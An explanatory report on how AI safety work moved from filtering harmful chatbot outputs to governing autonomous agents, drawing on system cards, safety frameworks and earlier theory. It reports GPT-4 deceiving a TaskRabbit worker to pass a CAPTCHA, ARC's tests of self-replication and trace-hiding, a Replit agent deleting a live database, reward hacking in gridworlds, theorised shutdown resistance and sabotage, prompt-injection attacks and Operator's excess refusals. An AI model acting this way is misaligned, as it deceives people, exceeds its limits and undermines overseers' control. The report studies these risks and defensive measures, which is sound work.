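# How AI safety attention moved from harmful chat outputs to autonomous actions

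## From chat replies to autonomous actions: terms, dates and rival explanations

AI safety is the field of research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. In 2022 and 2023, much of its practical work aimed to stop chatbots, programs like OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer typed questions, from saying harmful things such as insults, bomb recipes or bad medical advice. By 2026, much of the work concerned agents. An agent runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot (a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce more text), but it uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The worry is that an agent may take harmful actions, such as deleting files, spending money or entering someone else's computer.

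People disagree about why the emphasis moved. Models became more able to act, but long before ChatGPT existed, some researchers had warned about machines that act, and by 2024 several large companies also had agents to sell.

### One request, two systems

In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (2024), Toner, Bansemer and colleagues describe an agent that Google previewed in May 2024. When asked to return a pair of shoes, the agent finds the receipt in the customer's email, fills in the return form and schedules the pickup. A chat model given the same request would explain how returns usually work and perhaps draft a message to the shop. The customer would then decide whether to go ahead and, if so, find the receipt, fill in the form and book the pickup.

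Whether a model only chats or also acts depends less on the model than on the software around it, which developers call scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a goal, and the model replies with text, such as a request to search the mailbox for a receipt. The scaffolding then runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model for the next step. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or gets stuck. In 2023, the open-source projects AutoGPT and BabyAGI built this kind of scaffolding around existing chat models. They mostly got stuck, but they showed that getting a text-writing model to take actions was easier than many people had assumed.

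*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list of research needs, defines an agent as an AI that plans towards goals, adapts over several uncertain steps and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. That leaves plenty of room for argument over particular products. Toner and colleagues, writing up a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, don't try to draw a line. They give four characteristics that make a system more agentic:

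- Goal complexity: the system pursues long-term goals, or several at once, where a simpler one carries out a single defined task.
- Environment complexity: it copes with open-ended settings. The internet is a harder place to operate than a chessboard.
- Independent planning and adaptation: it makes its own plan and changes it when it has to. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* gives the example of a holiday-booking agent that tries another airline when the best flight is full.
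- Direct action: it does things itself, where a less agentic system hands information to a person.

A chatbot that advises a hacker scores low on direct action, because the hacker still has to type the commands. A system that plans and carries out a whole intrusion from one instruction scores high on all four. Direct action matters most for distinguishing output harm from action harm. Output harm comes from what a model says, such as abuse, dangerous instructions or bad advice, while action harm comes from what it does through tools, such as deleting data or entering a system without permission. The two overlap a little, since an agent that emails abuse to a customer causes both, but the distinction holds for most cases.

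The attacks differ too. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. In prompt injection, an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them against its user's wishes, so the user is the victim. For example, the shop's returns page might contain a line people can't see that tells any AI system to forward the customer's receipts to a stranger. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this indirect prompt injection, and calls it direct when the user types the overriding instructions. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults. For a chatbot, that can be as simple as typing hostile questions, but for an agent, testers may have to build a fake mailbox and set traps in it.

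### How chat models learned to refuse

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes the main training method. People wrote examples of good replies, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. People then ranked the model's replies, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make replies like the higher-ranked ones more likely. Human judges preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and toxic output fell. The same procedure produces refusals if people rank a refusal above a bomb recipe.

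Developers also added filters, separate programs that check what the user sends and what the model sends back. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's filter, which sorts text into sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. These categories resemble the options for reporting a post on social media. The paper cites YouTube and Reddit as platforms that already ran such systems at scale, and it lists customers' "brand risk" as one reason for wanting a filter.

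OpenAI borrowed a method as well as categories. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME, Perrigo (2023) reported that the company followed firms like Facebook in training a program on labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse until it could spot new ones. To get the labels, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text snippets to an outsourcing firm called Sama in November 2021. Sama's workers in Kenya also moderated posts for Facebook.

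There were differences from social media. *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on a filter from Facebook's parent company Meta, notes that a chatbot filter has to judge a question and its answer as a pair, and has to cover more kinds of harm than hate speech. But the unit of concern was still a piece of content. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, defined safety for generative AI as "reducing potentially harmful outputs". For an image generator they turned this into a number, the safe rate on a fixed set of prompts:

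safe rate = 1 − (harmful images ÷ all images generated)

They then gave an image generator 10,226 prompts, about half of them deliberately provocative, and used software to label the resulting images for harm. The definition suited a system that can only make images, but it would suit an agent badly. A command to delete a company's database contains nothing hateful, sexual or violent, so a filter built around those categories has no basis for blocking it.

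### Agents before chatbots

In 2023, Hao and colleagues at Google treated content moderation as part of AI safety. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, had described AI safety as a field about the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The older usage came from people who were thinking about agents, most of them hypothetical.

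Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, gather resources and guard their goals against change, unless their designers take explicit steps to prevent it. The system doesn't have to be malicious, because a machine is less likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, while switched off. The accompanying talk, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), applied this argument to a chess-playing robot, which would resist being unplugged and try to break into other machines to copy itself. Nobody could test the claim at the time because no system was nearly capable enough.

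In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted problems that researchers could work on straight away, and used an office-cleaning robot as their example. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything else in the room that could break. A general penalty for changing the room avoids the need for a list, but can make the robot resist changes that other people make. Amodei and colleagues also wrote that systems that only give people recommendations have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", while systems with direct control over the world can do damage that humans cannot necessarily correct. They had therefore distinguished output harm from action harm six years before ChatGPT, and thought action was the bigger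 problem.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned several of these problems into small simulations. Its agents move around a grid and learn from a visible reward, R. A second score, R*, is hidden from the agent and measures how well it does what the designers want. In one grid, a box blocks the short way to the goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step. It can get there in five steps by pushing the box down, but this leaves the box stuck in a corner, and the hidden score deducts 10 points. Pushing the box sideways takes seven steps and leaves it movable.

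| Route | Visible reward, R | Hidden score, R* |
|---|---|---|
| Short, box stuck | 50 − 5 = 45 | 45 − 10 = 35 |
| Longer, box movable | 50 − 7 = 43 | 43 |

An agent that learns from R alone will prefer the short route, even though its designers don't want it to. Leike and colleagues ran two learning algorithms on their grids. With some tuning, both became good at collecting the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden score wherever it differed from that reward.

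These problems later reappeared in new settings. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the cleaning robot's problems to AI assistants. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five of the 2017 grids, including the box puzzle, and adds versions set in office work, such as a database migration and a software deployment. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of how agents slip out of control during legitimate tasks, concludes that a long-running agent must retain both its objective and the limits on what it may do, which is close to the vase problem but involves servers.

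The move towards action harm was partly a return to an earlier concern, though this is easy to overstate. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers from a search that closed on 1 November 2023. Words such as "agent", "control" and "explore" stand out in the titles and abstracts, a sign that much of the work concerned reinforcement-learning agents, mostly in simulated environments. Yet the largest group of papers dealt with models that go wrong on noisy data or outliers, a problem that has little to do with agents. The review also leaves out most preprints, company research and online forums, so it probably undercounts the more speculative work on goal-seeking machines.

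An earlier count is consistent with this. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) tracked papers from 1985 to 2019 and found that interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers, drove most of the field's growth. Interruptibility (whether people can stop an agent) and reward hacking (whether it games its score) got less attention than the other topics. These two look most like the concerns of 2026, so attention has returned to what was a minority interest.

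### Turning points, 2022 to 2026

Most of the later dates below come from three works. *The Missing Boundary* cites a case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists the incident reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a week apart. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence for governments.

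| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | OpenAI describes InstructGPT and its training on human rankings | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* |
| August 2022 | OpenAI researchers publish their content filter | Markov and colleagues |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which gains a million users within a week | Perrigo |
| 2023 | AutoGPT and BabyAGI turn chat models into crude agents | Toner and colleagues |
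| November 2023 | Governments hold an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | Bengio and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Microsoft and Google promote agents at their developer conferences | Toner and colleagues |
| October 2024 | Anthropic lets Claude move a cursor and click buttons, in a public test | Scientific American |
| July 2025 | News breaks that Replit's agent has deleted a live database | *The Missing Boundary* |
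| February 2026 | The second *International AI Safety Report* drops bias, privacy and copyright from its scope | Bengio and colleagues |
| July 2026 | An international research agenda gives agent risks a prominent place | *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* |
| September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on incidents with their own models | *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* |

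These periods overlapped, although a list like this can make any sequence look inevitable. Crude agents appeared within about a year of ChatGPT, while work on chat filters was still very active.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation, which this report calls capability tracking, is that attention moved because models had become able to act. If it is right, work on action harm should come shortly after the ability and grow first where models first became competent, such as in programming. The attention should also last, since models rarely become less able, although a topic could still shrink if somebody solved it.

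The rise could be quite sudden on this view. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. A 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time at 95% per step, and about 82% of the time at 99%. A modest improvement in the model can therefore make an agent reliable enough that people trust it with their passwords.

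Anticipation is the view that attention moved before models could act, because people had argued that they would. If this is right, the work should start early and concentrate on the dangers described in the old arguments, such as resistance to being switched off or bad behaviour when no supervisor is present, even if none of these has happened yet. A year without accidents shouldn't affect the work much. The period around 2022 and 2023 fits this view poorly, because so much effort went into what models said even though Omohundro's argument was some fifteen years old. A defender can reply that the people who believed the argument carried on as before, while new product teams dealt with the chatbots. In that case there should be a steady minority of work on agents throughout those years.

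The least flattering explanation is salience, meaning that attention went to whatever products, events, money or prestige made prominent. Some evidence supports this. Scientific American described developers as promoting agents under pressure to show returns on multibillion-dollar investments. Commercial excitement was also ahead of what agents could do in May 2024, the month of the Microsoft and Google announcements. That month, participants in the CSET workshop asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

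If safety research were driven mainly by salience, it should jump after launches and well-publicised accidents, and its topics should follow vivid cases more closely than damaging ones. Interest in a problem should also fade when something newer comes along, whether or not the problem has gone away. Chatbots are a good test, because if researchers have lost interest in harmful answers while people are still being hurt by them, it is hard to argue that the field simply follows danger. A narrower scope doesn't always mean that interest has faded, though. Bengio and colleagues explain that their report leaves out bias and privacy partly to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel, which is a good reason to narrow its scope.

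All three explanations could be partly true, and I would be surprised if none of them were mixed together in practice.

A company can hardly sell an agent that never works, so some ability has to come first. Once agents are on sale, safety researchers can test them, drawing on the older arguments to decide what to test for. The most informative period for comparing the explanations is 2023 and early 2024, when agents were famous but nearly useless. Capability tracking predicts little safety work on agents in that period, salience predicts a burst starting with AutoGPT, and anticipation predicts work that was already under way.

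"Attention" also means something different in each kind of record. A company's report on a new model shows what the company chose to test and was willing to publish. A count of papers reflects decisions that researchers made months or years earlier, whereas a grant reflects a funder's guess about what will matter later. Speeches take little effort, while laws take a long time to pass. A paper and a law from the same month may therefore reflect concerns from quite different times.

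Work on chat outputs can also shrink as a share of the field while growing in absolute terms, and it hasn't stopped. *BELLS-O* (June 2026), an evaluation of the filters that supervise language models, still sorts harmful requests and responses into categories such as hate speech, self-harm and sexual content. It covers three of the four systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and treats the fourth, loss of control, as not applicable to testing such filters.

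## What companies reported when they released models

When a company releases a language model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. Because the cards are dated, a series of them is useful historical evidence. In March 2023, OpenAI's card for GPT-4 dealt mostly with what the model might say. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and Google gave about as much room to what their models might do as to what they might say. They kept the chat tests and made room by publishing much longer documents.

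### Counting pages

Page counts give a rough comparison of the cards. The count, to the nearest half page, includes the main text on particular risks and the safeguards against them, but not introductions, training data, general remarks on testing, or appendices. A passage counts as output harm if the damage would come through the model's answers, and as action harm if it would come through the model's use of tools. Advice on building a weapon, however deadly, is output harm because a person would still have to build it. Passages that fit neither category, or mix the two, count as other.

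OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) is a short example of the method. Operator, released that January, was an agent that viewed screenshots of a web browser and controlled the browser with a cursor and keyboard.

| Part of the Operator card | Output harm (pages) | Action harm (pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on risky tasks | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tests of biological tools and autonomy | 0 | 2 |
| Harmful tasks | 0.5 | 2 |
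| Mistakes, confirmations, refusals, supervision | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prompt injection | 0 | 2 |
| Release to outside developers | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0.5 | 10 |

Harmful actions account for about 95% of what OpenAI reported about Operator. This figure overstates how far OpenAI's attention had moved from chat outputs, because OpenAI built Operator on GPT-4o, a chat model with its own system card, and mainly reported what was new.

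The same rule gives rougher results for five other documents: OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* and *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Model and date | Main headings | Output harm | Action harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Hallucinations, harmful content, bias, disinformation, weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, emergent behaviour, interactions with other systems, economic impacts, acceleration, overreliance | 77% | 16% |
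| GPT-4o, 2024 | Voice, text and images; dangerous capabilities; societal impacts | Most | A little |
| Operator, January 2025 | Harmful tasks, model mistakes, prompt injections | 5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Chat safeguards, honesty, agentic safety, alignment | 63% of pages 37–63 | 37% of pages 37–63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, harmlessness, agentic safety | One paragraph of the summary | One slightly longer paragraph |
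| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, safeguards against misuse, loss of control | 38% of pages 21–92 | 35% of pages 21–92 |

The figure for Opus 4.5 excludes the alignment assessment, which starts on page 64 and tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Including it would probably raise the share for action harm.

The results also depend on how companies label their material. Under "loss of control", Google includes five pages on whether AI is speeding up AI research. The count classifies these pages as "other"; counting them as action harm would raise that category from 35% to 42%. In OpenAI's PDF on GPT-4o, the sentence introducing outside tests refers to "dangerous capabilities", while the same sentence in the web version refers to "general autonomous capabilities". Classifying the two versions by their introductions would therefore give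 different results.

### Testing GPT-4 for autonomy

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, from fields including fairness, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, and trust and safety (policing abuse on online platforms). It acknowledged that the way it found them probably favoured risks already "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The results mostly concerned text. GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and on a standard test it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

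One group, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and gather resources without human help. OpenAI justified the test with an argument much like Omohundro's about self-protection and resources, though it called the risk speculative. Nobody had suffered an accident of this kind and there was no product to protect, so the test is good evidence that OpenAI was anticipating harm from autonomous actions.

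ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it write and run code, reason in text and hand work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a rented cloud computer with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included running a phishing attack against a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces.

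In another task, GPT-4 had to get people to do small jobs through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace. It asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The worker asked if it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was and should invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

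The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found GPT-4 ineffective overall at replicating, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. This finding offers limited reassurance because ARC tested only early versions of the model and could not fine-tune them, meaning train them further for the task. The released version could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems, and limits in both areas had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final model before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

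A success would have been alarming whatever the set-up, but a failure might only have meant that the software loop around the model was crude. Developers had little experience of building agents in 2022 and early 2023, so it was hard to tell this from a limit of the model itself. The TaskRabbit exchange shows that GPT-4 could tell a plausible lie in pursuit of a task that ARC had set, but it doesn't show that the model could operate autonomously.

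Tools already made a difference in a narrower area, chemistry. One tester connected GPT-4 to a search of the scientific literature, a molecule database, a synthesis planner and a program that checked whether chemicals were for sale. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found alternative compounds that were for sale. The tester ordered one, and it arrived at the tester's home even though the supplier had insisted on a university or laboratory address. OpenAI didn't know why. It warned that someone could use the same method to look for alternatives to dangerous compounds.

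Outside testers still worked under tight conditions in 2026. METR (2026), an organisation that grew out of ARC's testing team, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, a short time to examine a model far more capable than GPT-4. It used five tasks, mainly to test whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own AI research. METR did not assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

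### Safeguards for an agent that can buy things

OpenAI released Operator three months after Anthropic's public test of computer use. The Decoder (2025), citing The Information, reported that worries about prompt injection had delayed the release. Meanwhile, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had criticised Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards. He was criticising a competitor, but the reported delay suggests that OpenAI considered the danger real.

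OpenAI considered three ways Operator could do harm. The user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a mistake, or someone might attack the model through a website. The first risk was familiar from chatbots, but the other two needed new tests.

OpenAI tested Operator without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from customers. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: one email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order, and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. A chatbot might get the same date wrong, but the user would have to copy it into the calendar.

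The main remedy was to have Operator ask the user for confirmation before an action that affected the outside world, such as sending a message or completing a purchase. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced OpenAI's instruction to the model in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025). Operator was to ask before the final step of such a task but not before intermediate ones, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. This seems sensible, since people who have to approve every click will soon stop reading what they approve. In a test with 607 tasks, Operator asked on average in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

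OpenAI blocked Operator from websites that could help with prohibited activities and trained it to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers and stock trades. In testing, it refused these tasks 94% of the time. On sites where a mistake could do more damage, such as email sites, a "watch mode" paused Operator whenever the user stopped paying attention or left the page.

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had succeeded against earlier versions of the model. Without protection, 62% of them succeeded against Operator. Adding warnings to its instructions reduced this to 47%, and the rate for the final model was 23%. A separate monitor checked the screen and paused the agent when it detected a likely attack. It caught 76 of 77 attempts, and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If the false alarms are independent, a task with 30 harmless screens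 has about a 10% chance of at least one.

Operator's caution also led it to refuse harmless requests. In a standard chat test, it avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had tuned the first release to be especially careful.

OpenAI kept the design when it moved Operator to its newer o3 model in May 2025. Its card for that version again lists confirmations, watch mode, refusals of the riskiest tasks and the prompt-injection monitor. By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting much better defences. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2% of the time when they had 15 attempts. The zero in the browser scenarios isn't directly comparable with Operator's 23%, which came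 from a different test using scenarios OpenAI had picked because attacks had worked in them before.

### The white paper that came first

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, had covered much of this in December 2023. It set out seven practices for keeping agents safe and making sure someone is accountable when they cause harm. It described GPT-4 as able to complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, so it was mostly about systems that didn't exist yet.

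Shavit and colleagues' central example is a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have prevented this by making the model more reliable, the company running the agent by requiring approval before purchases, the user by not giving the agent spending power, and the airline by insisting on a human's consent. Each of them can therefore blame the others. To address this, they wanted agreed minimum practices for each party, with at least one person or organisation accountable for any uncompensated direct harm.

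Most of the seven practices have a recognisable counterpart in Operator.

| Practice proposed in 2023 | Closest match in Operator, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Evaluate whether the agent suits the task | Trial run of 100 likely tasks |
| Limit its actions and require approval | Off-limits sites and tasks, confirmations |
| Set its default behaviour | Asks before final steps with outside effects |
| Make its activity legible | User can watch it work in the browser |
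| Monitor it automatically | Prompt-injection monitor, checks for abuse |
| Make it attributable | Rules against impersonation |
| Keep it interruptible | Pauses when the user leaves or the monitor detects an attack |

Attributability is the weakest match. OpenAI's rules barred users from impersonating others or misleading people about the extent to which they were dealing with an agent, but the Operator card describes no way for a shop to trace an agent to its user.

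The resemblance doesn't prove that the white paper shaped the product, since asking before spending someone's money is a familiar idea that an engineer could have had independently. A more direct link is that four of the paper's 16 authors (Agarwal, Ahmad, Beutel and Robinson) also appear in the Operator card's acknowledgements. At least some of the people at OpenAI who had worried about agents in advance later helped release one, which makes it hard to separate concern that came before the products from concern that the products prompted.

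Other companies reported some of the same practices. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on monitoring how its staff use its models and on sandboxing, or confining an agent to a closed-off environment. Google has a section on monitoring and preventing misbehaviour by its own AI.

### Whether chat safety shrank

Harmful outputs took up a smaller share of later reports, but no fewer pages. They filled about 16 pages of the GPT-4 system card. In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, chat safeguards and honesty filled 17 pages, not counting any tests of help with weapons. Google's report had 27 pages on weapons and manipulation alone. The growth is clearest for weapons, which filled about a page and a half of the GPT-4 card and 12 pages of Google's report.

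Anthropic's list of chat topics didn't shrink either. The introduction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions tests of user wellbeing, a subject that had no heading of its own in the chat-safeguards section of the Opus 4.5 card. The September 2026 summary for Opus 5.5 still covered child safety, mental health, elections and political bias.

Companies did change what they chose to advertise. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the short safety paragraph near the top is about agents. Anthropic reports there that the model is less likely to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed its limits, that it resists prompt injection better, and that the company added tests based on real incidents. The Anthropic card contains less flattering results. Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers slightly less often than its predecessor in single exchanges, mainly because of questions about illegal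 substances, and did worse in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. It also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the agent tests, which Anthropic ran without its usual extra safeguards. Someone who read only the announcement might think that Anthropic had lost interest in chat, and would get too favorable an impression of the model's safety as an agent.

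The length of a company's report is a poor guide to its effort, because a company that tests a lot but publishes little will look careless. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi contrasted Anthropic's 150-page system card with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies mentioned tests without giving the results. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi criticized a later OpenAI card for disclosing less than Anthropic's. The companies also reported prompt injection in different ways. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI published benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 without separating coding, browsing and other uses, while Google gave only improvements relative to older models.

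Companies also move material between documents. More than 60 pages of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report cover the danger that its models might act against their developers' wishes, and the Opus 5.5 card refers readers to that report for the overall assessment. No heading in the first 92 pages of Google's report mentions hate speech or self-harm, but that is weak evidence that Google stopped testing for them, since it wrote the report about its most severe risks.

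## What companies' standing safety frameworks cover

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, whereas a system card describes one model. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

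Companies' safety frameworks mostly deal with the worst outcomes. OpenAI's covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Insults and bad medical advice fall far below that, so their absence from a framework is little evidence of how much a company worried about them. Frameworks are more useful for showing which severe risks companies worried about, whether from a model's answers or its actions.

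### From a capability to a decision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a category for AI self-improvement, which developed from an older "model autonomy" category. OpenAI deals with self-improvement in five steps.

1. Capability: OpenAI names the ability that worries it, here a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that improves the model itself.
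2. Threshold: a capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can do AI research with no human help. Another sign of Critical would be a jump like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and the pace lasting for several months.
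3. Test: OpenAI runs automated tests and decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best scaffolding available, and still treat the result as a minimum. They can add "deep dives", such as studies by outside experts.
4. Safeguard: at High, OpenAI requires tighter security controls, partly so that nobody can steal the model. At Critical, it must halt development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.
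5. Decision: the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and the safeguards. It makes a recommendation, which top management can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

The same steps apply to cyberattacks, where the top threshold is Critical. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra had reached that threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

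OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got this far. But the company was still rewriting it in mid-August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Version by version

The table leaves out minor updates. "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons unless the entry is more specific.

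| Date | Framework | Autonomy and loss of control | Other severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Autonomous replication | Catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons |
| December 2023 | OpenAI Beta | Model autonomy | Weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Autonomy, AI research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 | AI research; replication only a checkpoint | Weapons, cyberattacks |
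| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | AI research, deceptive models | Weapons, cyberattacks |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | AI self-improvement; replication and long-range autonomy for research only | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks; nuclear for research only |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | AI research, misalignment | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Automated research, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Chemical and biological weapons |

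All three companies' frameworks covered autonomy from the start, but the companies gradually changed what they meant by it. Anthropic's original threshold concerned models that could copy themselves and keep themselves running, which is roughly what ARC had tested GPT-4 for. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would no longer automatically have to put them in place.

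According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic had wanted "some threshold" while it worked out what the threats were, but later decided that the level of ability it had set didn't justify its next tier of protection. At the same time, it added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025 it split that threshold into two, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress.

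By July 2026 the bar was higher. Models now cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic gives an example of doubling. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress

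year at double speed: 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress

Anthropic revised this threshold in both April and July 2026, and admits that it has been hard to put into practice.

A model that speeds up research isn't necessarily doing anything its owners didn't want, so it is a stretch to count this as harm from a model's actions. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for misaligned AI fits better, since it covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. Such sabotage is much closer than faster research to what Omohundro worried about in 2007.

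### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published its first framework, labelled Beta, in December 2023. The second version set five criteria for tracking a risk. The harm had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI then split "model autonomy" into three parts. It kept tracking self-improvement, because a sudden acceleration in AI research would be new and might be impossible to undo. It made a "research category" of autonomous replication and of long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said its accounts of how these two abilities would lead to severe harm were not mature enough, so it would work on better accounts and on tests.

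OpenAI demoted long-range autonomy in its safety framework but still addresses it. If a model has long-range autonomy and High ability in any tracked category, the framework lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a possible response. OpenAI also requires such safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber ability, because it worries that a model that can both hack and work alone for long periods might get around the systems that monitor it.

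*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a High rating for self-improvement triggers only security controls. OpenAI would have to secure a model that does the work of a good engineer throughout the company, but that rating doesn't require OpenAI to check whether the model might sabotage the work.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework entirely, arguing that the risk didn't meet the framework's criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

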